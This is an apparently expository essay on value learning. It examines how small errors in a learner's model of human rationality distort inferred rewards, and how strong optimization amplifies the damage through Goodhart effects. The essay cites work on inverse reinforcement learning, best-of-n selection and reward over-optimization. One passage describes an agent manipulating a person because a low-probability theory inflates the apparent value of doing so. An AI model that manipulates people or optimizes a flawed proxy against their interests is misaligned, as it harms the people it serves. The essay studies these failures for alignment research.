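# Small errors in a value learner's model of human rationality, and what strong optimization does to them

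## The question and the concepts it needs

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that uses people's behavior to infer what they want, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full. Take a scheduling assistant that records whether one person goes to the gym each morning. A session takes 5 units of effort immediately and brings 30 units of better health twenty days later. On reflection, the person would give a benefit 95 percent as much weight for each further day of delay, but in the morning they are more short-sighted and use 90 percent, so they mostly stay at home. The assistant's designers assumed slightly too little short-sightedness and set the figure at 95 percent. The assistant therefore infers a health benefit of about 10 units instead of 30, and if it controls the calendar, it stops booking the gym.

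Nobody can specify exactly how people's wants lead to their actions, so every value learner relies on an assumption about this that is wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate assumption is enough to infer mostly accurately what a person wants, or whether a slight error in the assumption can produce a large error in the result. If it can, they think the problem may be practically insurmountable. A second worry arises when a system acts on what it has inferred. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, hold that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. If so, a flaw that does little harm in a weak system could ruin the results of a strong one.

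### From wants to actions and back

A reward function assigns a number to each state or action for how good it is, and here it represents the person's values. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward twenty steps away is multiplied by γ²⁰. At γ = 0.90, the 30 units of health are worth only 3.65 in the morning's decision, and the session is worth 3.65 − 5 = −1.35. At γ = 0.95, they are worth 10.75, and the session is worth +5.75.

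A behavioral model is the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function produces the person's policy. The most common one apart from plain optimality is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that follows if the person takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on, and the sum runs over all the actions open to the person. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes choices as uniformly random at β = 0 and approaching perfection as β grows without limit. If staying at home is worth 0, going to the gym is worth −1.35 and β = 1, the formula gives a probability of going to the gym of 0.26 / (0.26 + 1), or about one morning in five. With β = 3, the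 person goes on fewer than one morning in fifty.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same formula for one-off choices, with the reward in place of Q. With two options, the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their rewards. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe that curve as still the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

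*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two respectable reasons for the formula: it is the least committal (maximum entropy) distribution that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behavior, and it describes an agent that has to spend energy on finding out which option is best. The same paper objects that noise does not cover all the ways in which people fail to act well. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options picks the better one at least half the time, whatever β is. In the gym example, the session is worth +5.75 by the person's own reflective standard, yet the person skips it four mornings in five, which no value of β can produce. Horter and colleagues give a laboratory example, the Linda problem, in which most people judge it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Their remedy is to lower β for each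 comparison in which a language model, used as a judge, suspects a bias. The suspect comparison then counts for less, but still in the wrong direction.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers reward from behavior by running a behavioral model backwards. Suppose the assistant already has the right β and the right cost of a session. One visit in five mornings corresponds to a value difference of −1.35, and adding back the 5 units of effort leaves 3.65 for the discounted health benefit. Dividing by 0.122, which is 0.90 to the twentieth power, would undo the discounting correctly and give the true value of 30. The assistant instead divides by 0.358, which is 0.95 to the twentieth power, and gets 10.2. This is the inferred reward, or proxy reward, which the system then optimizes in place of the true one.

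Misspecification is any difference between the assumed behavioral model and the way the person really acts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, put it formally. The assumed model is a function f from reward functions to policies, a different function g produces the real behavior, and the learner settles on a reward which, fed through f, gives the policy that g gave for the true reward. Nothing in this procedure sounds an alarm. A benefit of 10.2 discounted at 0.95 predicts one visit in five mornings, exactly what the assistant recorded, so more mornings of data would only make it surer of the wrong number. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general impossibility theorem in this spirit in 2018.)

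A wrong discount rate is also among the milder errors, because a single rate is already a simplification. Behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a gym example with k = 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a preference merely because time has passed, so no constant discount factor γ can reproduce this change of mind. A learner that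 assumes a fixed rate for someone who discounts hyperbolically will get the shape of the discount curve wrong, whichever rate it picks.

### Two steps, either of which can amplify

A flawed behavioral model can lead to a bad outcome in two steps. First, the error about the person becomes an error in the inferred reward. Second, the error in the reward becomes regret, which is the true value lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best available one. The size of the regret may depend on how hard the system optimizes. In the gym case, the best policy is to go every morning, which is worth 5.75 per session. An assistant that cancels every session delivers 0, so the regret is 5.75 per session.

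The first step amplified the error a good deal. A gap of 0.05 in the discount rate cut the inferred benefit to a third because the gap compounds over twenty days of delay. Had the benefit arrived the next day, the same gap would have produced an estimate of 28.4, an error that hardly matters. In the second step, the harm from a wrong estimate depends on how much effort a session takes. If the estimate is still 3.65 in the morning's terms but a session takes 2 units of effort, the estimate exceeds the effort. The assistant then books the gym every day and the regret is zero, even though the reward error is as large as before.

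Small reward errors can do harm too. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure success by the distance between the parameters of the true and the inferred reward. They leave the resulting performance out of their theorems because a learner usually infers a reward to use it in a new environment, and some new environments magnify small differences between the two rewards. Suppose the inferred reward is too high by 0.01 in one state. This matters little if a system passes through that state once, but if it can stay there forever, with a discount rate of 0.99, the overestimate totals 1.

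Skalse and Abate object to that choice of distance. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original, although both rank all policies in the same order. A reward function and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but scaling both toward zero brings them arbitrarily close together. Skalse and Abate want a distance that is small only when it would be safe to optimize the inferred reward, so they use the STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies.

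So a proof that reward inference degrades gently doesn't establish how much value a strong optimizer would lose. Experiments on over-optimization measure that kind of loss, but can leave out the errors that come from misjudging human rationality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxy reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, on the verdicts of a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Because these labels carry no human bias, the setup isolates the second step, optimizing the learned reward. The researchers note that the gap between people's labels and their actual intent is a further source of error, which they did not capture.

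### What counts as small, and what counts as catastrophic

An error in the behavioral model can be small in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between them. Hong and colleagues define two, both using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their weighted divergence fixes the reward at its true value and averages over situations, weighting each by how often the person encounters it. Their worst-case divergence is the largest divergence over all situations and all possible rewards. A negative result is therefore strongest when it holds even for models that are close in the worst case, and a guarantee is strongest when it requires closeness only on average.

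A model that is close to correct on average can still be badly wrong in rare situations, and an optimizer may select exactly those situations. Demski and Garrabrant give a bound for a cautious rule called quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted range of options. If the average error over the whole range is at most c, the expected overestimate among the selected options is at most c/f. When f is one in a thousand, this bound is 1,000c.

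The third sense is smallness in a parameter, such as a discount rate of 0.95 in place of 0.90. Errors of this kind are easy to make. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the discount factor is often chosen somewhat arbitrarily. These errors need not be small in either of the other senses. Given the true reward, the assistant's model predicts that the person will go to the gym on more than 99 mornings in 100, but the person goes on about 20. Someone who calls the assistant slightly wrong is judging it by the parameter, even though its predictions of behavior are badly wrong.

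An outcome counts as catastrophic if the regret is close to the full range between the best policy and the worst, or if the outcome is worse than no optimization at all. An outcome can meet one condition without the other. If the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, a system that moves a person from 0.9 to 0.8 does harm with a regret of only 0.2, while the regret is 0.8 for a system that helps by moving someone from 0.1 to 0.2. The gym assistant meets both conditions. Left alone, the person averages 1.2 units a morning from occasional visits, and with the assistant gets none. The full range in this case is only a few gym sessions, since regret as a share of the range measures how completely a system fails and not how much is at stake.

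Similar distinctions have been made for unlimited optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak case, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong case, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define these cases more precisely. In their weak case, the expected true value stays below a bound that is lower than its maximum, and in their strong case it falls to its minimum. They add a benign case, in which the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure vanishes among the top-scoring options, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove harm.

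### How hard a system optimizes

Optimization strength is how far a system pushes its choices toward the highest inferred reward. The simplest measure is the number of options searched. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n options from a starting policy, scores each with the inferred reward, and keeps the top one. With n = 1 the system just follows the starting policy, and optimization gets stronger as n grows.

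A second measure is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. It is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each choice than the starting policy did. For best-of-n, researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for a thousand options and 10 for sixty thousand. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. If the starting policy has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n is. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can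 alter behavior a lot.

The third measure is inverse regularization. The system maximizes the inferred reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimization. The solution multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(reward / penalty weight), which applies the Boltzmann formula to optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the Boltzmann formula itself in this way, with 1/α in place of β, and defines optimization pressure as exp(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. The designer sets this number in an optimizer, whereas β in a behavioral model describes a person's reliability. If the gym assistant starts from the person's own habits, a penalty weight of 1 reduces visits from 20 mornings in a hundred to 6, and average true value from 1.2 to 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, both are close to zero.

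In that example, true value falls as soon as optimization begins, because the inferred reward ranks the only two options backwards. Goodharting is a more treacherous pattern, in which true value first rises and then falls as a system optimizes a proxy harder. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. The causal and adversarial mechanisms involve interventions or rival agents, while the other two need only selection.

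Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so that selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the gain in proxy score divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each extra unit of proxy brings half a unit of true value on average, so true value still rises. Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Gao and colleagues expect this form to be the main cause of the downturns they measured. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it may not appear under weak optimization, so good results there are poor evidence about what happens under strong optimization.

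## A short-sighted person read as a rational one

The gym assistant's model correctly included the user's discounting of the future but had the wrong rate. A cruder mistake is to assume that a person has foresight they lack. Suppose an employee can take one of two training courses. The short one brings a benefit of 1 after two months, and the long one brings a benefit of 10 after six months. The employee plans four months ahead and gives no weight to anything later, so they always choose the short course. On reflection, they would discount benefits by a factor of 0.95 a month, which makes the short course worth 0.95² × 1 = 0.90 and the long one worth 0.95⁶ × 10 = 7.35.

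A learner that uses the right discount rate but assumes full foresight will misread this choice. It will infer that, for someone who takes the short course, 0.95² times the near benefit is worth at least as much as 0.95⁶ times the far one. The far benefit would then be at most 1/0.95⁴, or about 1.23, times the near one. The true ratio is 10. The learner would reach the same bound if the long course brought 100 or 10,000, because nothing after the fourth month affects what the employee does. Suppose the learner knows that the short course brings 1 and initially considers every value from 0 to 20 equally likely for the long one. Its average estimate for the long course starts at 10, the true value, and falls to 0.61 after it watches the employee.

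The damage depends on what the learner controls. An assistant that only recommends courses will recommend the short one, which this employee was going to take anyway. But suppose the assistant replaces an office that has been assigning such employees to the two courses by coin toss, with an average true value of 4.1. A weak optimizer, with a penalty weight of 1 for departing from the coin toss, sends 61 employees in 100 to the short course, and the average falls to 3.4. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it sends 99 in 100, and the average falls to just under 1. An optimizer that also controlled the training budget would close the long course if doing so let it raise the short course's benefit from 1 to 1.1, even on its highest estimate of the long course's value.

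However, this modeling error is large. Given the true benefits, a Boltzmann model with full foresight and β = 1 predicts that the employee will take the short course about once in 630 choices, but the employee takes it every time. The example therefore provides no evidence about the effects of small errors.

### Simulated biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested misreadings of this kind for a range of biases. They used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's true reward function. Inferring it from what subjects did or reported would require the kind of assumption being tested.

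They started from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that may follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

A rational planner applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Each simulated bias changes one part of this procedure. Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives Boltzmann noise. Raising the probabilities to a high power and rescaling them gives an illusion of control, in which the person plans as if the most likely outcome were certain. Giving extra weight to good or bad outcomes produces optimism or pessimism. Taking the logarithm of the rewards, with an extra multiplier for losses, imitates loss aversion. Myopia has two versions. One lowers γ, and the other stops the planner after h rounds, so that rewards more than h steps away never enter the plan. The employee has the second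 kind of myopia, with h = 4.

The first tests used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behavior and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, so approximation caused no error. The researchers scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability it gave the true reward function. A learner that gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score 4.16. Learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did far worse than learners with the correct model of the bias. Some did worse than if they had skipped the inference and kept their prior beliefs, which is what the learner in the employee's case should have done.

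In one of their illustrations, which is close to that case, a person crosses a small grid of ice with holes and two rewards, a smaller one at the bottom and a larger one at the top. A person who plans four or fewer steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks toward it. The learner infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would take that route only if that were true.

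Short-sighted behavior can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behavior does, if the learner models the short-sightedness correctly. The same was true of every other bias except loss aversion, at some setting of each. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, against 1.386 for an even guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they didn't, which lowered the log loss to 0.690.

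The driving task also shows how loosely the error in a reward is tied to the loss from optimizing it. Using a method that returns a single estimate of the reward weights, the researchers recovered weights with a cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.999 for the three-step driver, 0.940 for the five-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver. They then optimized each estimate, on a scale where the best possible trajectory scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. The scores were 0.939, 0.981 and 0.856. The worst estimate still delivered most of the value, and the best estimate came second. (The learner knew each driver's horizon, and its search started from the true weights, so this is a favorable setting.)

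A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the Boltzmann assumption by a wide margin. Even confusing the two versions of myopia did less harm than ignoring myopia. The employee's case shows why. A learner that sets the planning horizon at five months instead of four still expects a benefit in month six to have no effect on the choice, so it learns nothing about the long course and keeps its estimate of 10. If it sets the horizon at six months, the whole error comes back. If the employee's true horizon were five months, overestimating it by one month would be enough to cause the same error.

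### Actions, information and plans

A learner can misjudge more than a person's foresight. *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes mistakes about what a person could do, knew and was planning. If a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that they strongly preferred not to. It is also hard to decide what counts as an action. Suppose a video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that cameras don't record. Developers who use an off-the-shelf program to label actions accept its answer to this question without having considered it.

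Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, isolated the mistake about available options. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive pack of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The researchers then simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Each person chose the best route from a list, and a robot that assumed a different list inferred how much the person disliked lava and delay. The researchers measured regret as how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct list.

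In most of these runs the wrong list did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every type of mismatch. When both lists contained the best route, a robot list that left out some of the person's options raised regret by 0.04 on average, and one that added options lowered it by 0.04. These averages match because swapping the two lists turns each harmful case into an equally helpful one. Regret was much higher when the best route was only on the robot's list and each list contained routes missing from the other, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7 in the worst case. If the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. In one example, it concluded that a person who had picked the lesser of two bad routes was trying to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

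In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoids the lava and stops elsewhere. The regret was 0.67, which Freedman and colleagues present as an outsized effect of a small incorrect assumption. The assumption adds only one route to the list of options, but it makes a larger difference to what the robot should have expected the person to do, since someone who dislikes lava would have good reason to take that route.

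A learner that is wrong about what a person knows can similarly misread their preferences. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew this infers that they like walks. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it might appear to enjoy resetting passwords.

They also give a small quantitative model of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing raises it by R, and each day of delay lowers it slightly. A rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, so a learner that assumes she is rational with random noise takes each day of waiting as evidence that R is small. After six days, it is very confident that she cares less about finishing the paper than about avoiding the effort. She finishes on the last day. The learner then attributes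 her behavior to a high level of noise, and its estimate of R returns roughly to where it began, so it has learned almost nothing about her values from nine days of observation. A second learner also allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care. If both learners had to act on day six, only the first would remove the paper from her calendar.

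Long-term plans raise a further difficulty, because choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can mean choosing the wrong one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but a minor mistake about how the task leads to the goal may bring it below 99, making the first model the more accurate of the two. The problem with the first model becomes apparent only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task, and a system that optimizes the inferred reward might give the person more boring tasks.

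Richer data might expose the false model, since people who work toward a goal go about a task differently from people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but don't rely on it. They point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted words better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory favored the trees. A learner's records also tend to omit the informative moments. For example, a web company may know that a student read course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or the internship that followed.

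In the last example, predicting a person's behavior, however accurately, can't settle what he values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of hypothetical situations. People who know about addiction may still judge that he doesn't value it, but that judgment doesn't come from the data on his behavior.

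### Behavior fixes only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and bias and turns R into the observed policy π, so p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows π exactly in every situation, so no further observation could help.

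The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces π regardless of the reward. Behavior therefore narrows down the planner-reward pair but does not restrict the reward function on its own. In the employee's case, all of the following pairs lead to the short course every time.

| Planner | Values | Course that an optimizer of those values picks |
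|---|---|---|
| Looks four months ahead | Short course 1, long course 10 | Long |
| Looks all the way ahead | Short course 1, long course 1.2 | Short |
| Takes the short course whatever the values | Everything 0 | Either |
| Maximizes immediate reward | 1 for choosing the short course, otherwise 0 | Short |
| Minimizes immediate reward | −1 for choosing the short course, otherwise 0 | Long |
| Looks four months ahead and picks the worst | Short course −1, long course −10 | Short, or neither if it can |

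The third, fourth and fifth rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct mechanically from any policy. The last row reverses the true pair. A person with planner p who wants R behaves identically to an anti-rational person who wants −R and systematically picks what is worst by that standard.

A system that assumes nothing about a person's rationality cannot guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret, because behavior cannot distinguish a reward function R from its negative, −R. For any policy, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the full range between the best and the worst policy, since any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. At least one of the two regrets is therefore half the range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. If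 the person's reward function is R and the system fully optimizes −R, it carries out the worst possible policy by the person's own standard.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, and this step adds little length, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a few instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The reversed pair differs from the true one by two minus signs, so it is about as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't exclude any of these pairs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about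 equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other pairs could split the complexity in the required proportion.

The argument has a gap, though, because it is only a conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The theorem has a one-line proof, and the claim that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible holds in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias would need (such as why anchoring on irrelevant numbers seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine), to disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational, and to the long failure to find a simple method. This suggests that the true pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain people's actual values and their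 actual way of planning. In that case the true pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the behavior in some form, would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. One can always replace the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe with an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

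The answer to this is that the true pair specifies how far the person falls short of their own values in every situation, which the policy alone does not. This extra information makes the pair longer unless a short program can extract it from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists. The appeal to simplicity is weakest against the reversed pair. A program that scores options by how bad they are and picks the lowest score is as short as one that scores them by how good they are and picks the highest, so a learner can't use simplicity to determine whether the person wants the score to be high or low. At least one assumption therefore has to come from outside the data, for instance that people usually do better than chance by their own standards. It is an open question how many more a learner needs. Armstrong and Mindermann call these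 normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help. In a poker game that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, a player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both accounts, but the reasoning behind it differs. To use that difference, an observer would have to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is hard when the reasoning takes place in a brain.

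### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

If no one can write down the right planner, a learner might try to learn it from data along with the reward. The theorem shows that this can't be done without further assumptions, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) added two in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The first is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second is either that the person is close to rational or that the learner already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. Their planner was a neural network that can imitate planning algorithms. When they assumed near-rationality, they first trained the network on simulated rational agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behavior.

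They tested the method on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of the simulated people were rational, and others were myopic, hyperbolic, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without random noise. Averaged over all these types, a network trained to assume perfect rationality earned 67 percent of the possible reward, and one trained to assume Boltzmann rationality earned 80 percent. Learning the bias raised this to 86 percent when the learner assumed people were nearly rational, and to 90 percent when it was given known rewards. But the neural planner was inaccurate. With rational demonstrators, a learner that used an exact planning algorithm earned 98 percent, against about 86 or 87 percent for the two learning methods, so the approximation reduced the reward by about as much as learning the bias increased it.

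The table below gives the results for demonstrators who were myopic but not noisy. The last column is the share of the demonstrator's actions that each learner predicted correctly after the researchers moved the walls.

| Learner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes rationality | 87.5% | 20.4% |
| Neural planner, assumes rationality | 82.8% | 54.1% |
| Neural planner, learned from tasks with known rewards | 81.0% | 54.9% |
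| Neural planner, started as rational, then learned | 82.6% | 56.1% |
| Neural planner, learned from scratch | 2.6% | 62.8% |

The learner that predicted behavior best earned almost no reward, while the one that predicted worst earned the most. The best predictor started with no assumption about rationality and found a planner and a set of rewards that together fit the behavior well but had little to do with what the person wanted. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, so even an excellent model can score poorly on prediction. A good fit to behavior is therefore not evidence that the error in the behavioral model is small.

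The top row also differs from the employee's case. A learner that treated a myopic person as rational lost only an eighth of the possible reward here, and with the exact planner, the same mistake about hyperbolic or overconfident people lost less than 4 percent. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a biased person eventually reaches the best square, a learner that assumes rationality can identify that square, then go there and stay. The employee never takes the long course, so a learner can't identify the best option this way. Unmodeled noise did far more harm. When otherwise rational demonstrators chose with Boltzmann noise, the exact planner that assumed perfect rationality got 9 percent of the possible reward.

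Later attempts are more realistic in some ways and easier in others. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimated which objects a driver tends to overlook. They recovered the biases of simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each. However, they assumed the reward was known and had no data from human drivers. In a simpler driving world, the more dangerous biases, such as ignoring parked cars, were the hardest to estimate. They also fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to a simulated driver who overlooks ice, letting it adjust the noise, the discount rate and a bonus for driving on ice. The fitted model drove more erratically than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two patches of ice that the driver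 crossed about equally often. The misspecification was visible in the model's predictions, unlike in the employee's case.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality assume that a person's policy is fixed. An employee, however, may learn to plan further ahead. A learner also can't simply take its model of people from a language model. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models of that time with a large dataset of human decisions, and found that the models overestimated how rational people are.

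### From unknown rationality to slightly misjudged rationality

The theorem, sometimes taken as proof that value learning is fragile, is about a learner that knows nothing about the planner and can therefore choose any. A learner with a slightly wrong model assumes one planner close to the true one, so it cannot choose the reversed or indifferent planner. If it assumes the employee has a five-month horizon, for example, it cannot conclude that the employee dislikes both courses, because a five-month planner with those values would take the long one, whose downside falls beyond the horizon.

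An appendix to the same paper does contain a case with a small error. An agent can leave a person alone or manipulate them into pursuing some goal that is easy to achieve. It gives a small probability ε to the theory that whatever the manipulated person pursues is what they truly value. Let V be the true value if the agent leaves the person alone, B the true value after manipulation, and A the value after manipulation according to the mistaken theory. The agent manipulates if

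εA + (1 − ε)B > V, which is the same as V − B < ε(A − B).

The left side of the second inequality is the person's loss, so the loss is less than ε times the gap between A and B. If rewards have a limit that keeps this gap below 100, the person loses less than 1 from a 1 percent error in belief. Without such a limit, the agent can look for a goal that makes A enormous, and the same 1 percent error can then justify almost any loss. A stronger optimizer will find larger values of A.

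That error lies in the agent's confidence, however, and the agent still assigns the true account 99 percent probability. A learner with a single, slightly wrong planner assigns the true one no probability. For such errors, Hong and colleagues prove bounds on how far myopia can distort the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount rate suggest that the distortion can be large.

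## When a better model of the person gives a better reward

If a better behavioral model reliably leads to a better reward, research can reduce the problem of misspecification step by step. Hong and colleagues looked for such a relationship and proved two theorems. One shows that a nearly perfect model can give a badly wrong reward, and the other gives a condition under which this can't happen.

Both theorems are about learners that use maximum likelihood, the usual method in large problems. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which can be one number or a list of numbers. For every candidate θ, the learner's model π̃(a | s; θ) gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The learner chooses the candidate under which the observed actions are most probable:

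θ̃ = the θ that minimizes the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the observed situations and actions

The person really acts according to a different function, π*, and has the true parameter θ*. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and the error in the model as a KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the person's behavior and q is the model's prediction. The divergence is zero if the two agree and large if the model gives a low probability to something the person often does. If a person goes to the gym on 20 percent of mornings and the model predicts 26 percent, the divergence is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.26) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.74), or about 0.01. If the model predicts 23 percent, the divergence is 0.0026, so halving the prediction error cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

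### A bad case built around the data

The negative theorem holds for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. However small the allowed divergence from the assumed model, a person can behave in a way that stays within it, in every situation and for every candidate reward, and still misleads the learner. The squared error in the inferred parameter θ is then more than half the largest that the range of θ permits. The theorem is meant to rule out bad luck with the data as the reason, because it requires every observed action to be the one the person was most likely to take.

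Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. A person prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Suppose it observes a single choice, 0.99. Under the model, the probability density at 0.99 is 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so the learner infers that θ is near 1.

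In fact this person's θ is near 0. They behave just as the model assumes, except in a tiny window around 0.99, where the density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the window is a little less than a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it about once in 2,000 choices, and the divergence is just under 0.01. Yet the density is far higher there than anywhere else, so 0.99 formally counts as the person's most likely action, and the learner ends up at the wrong end of the range.

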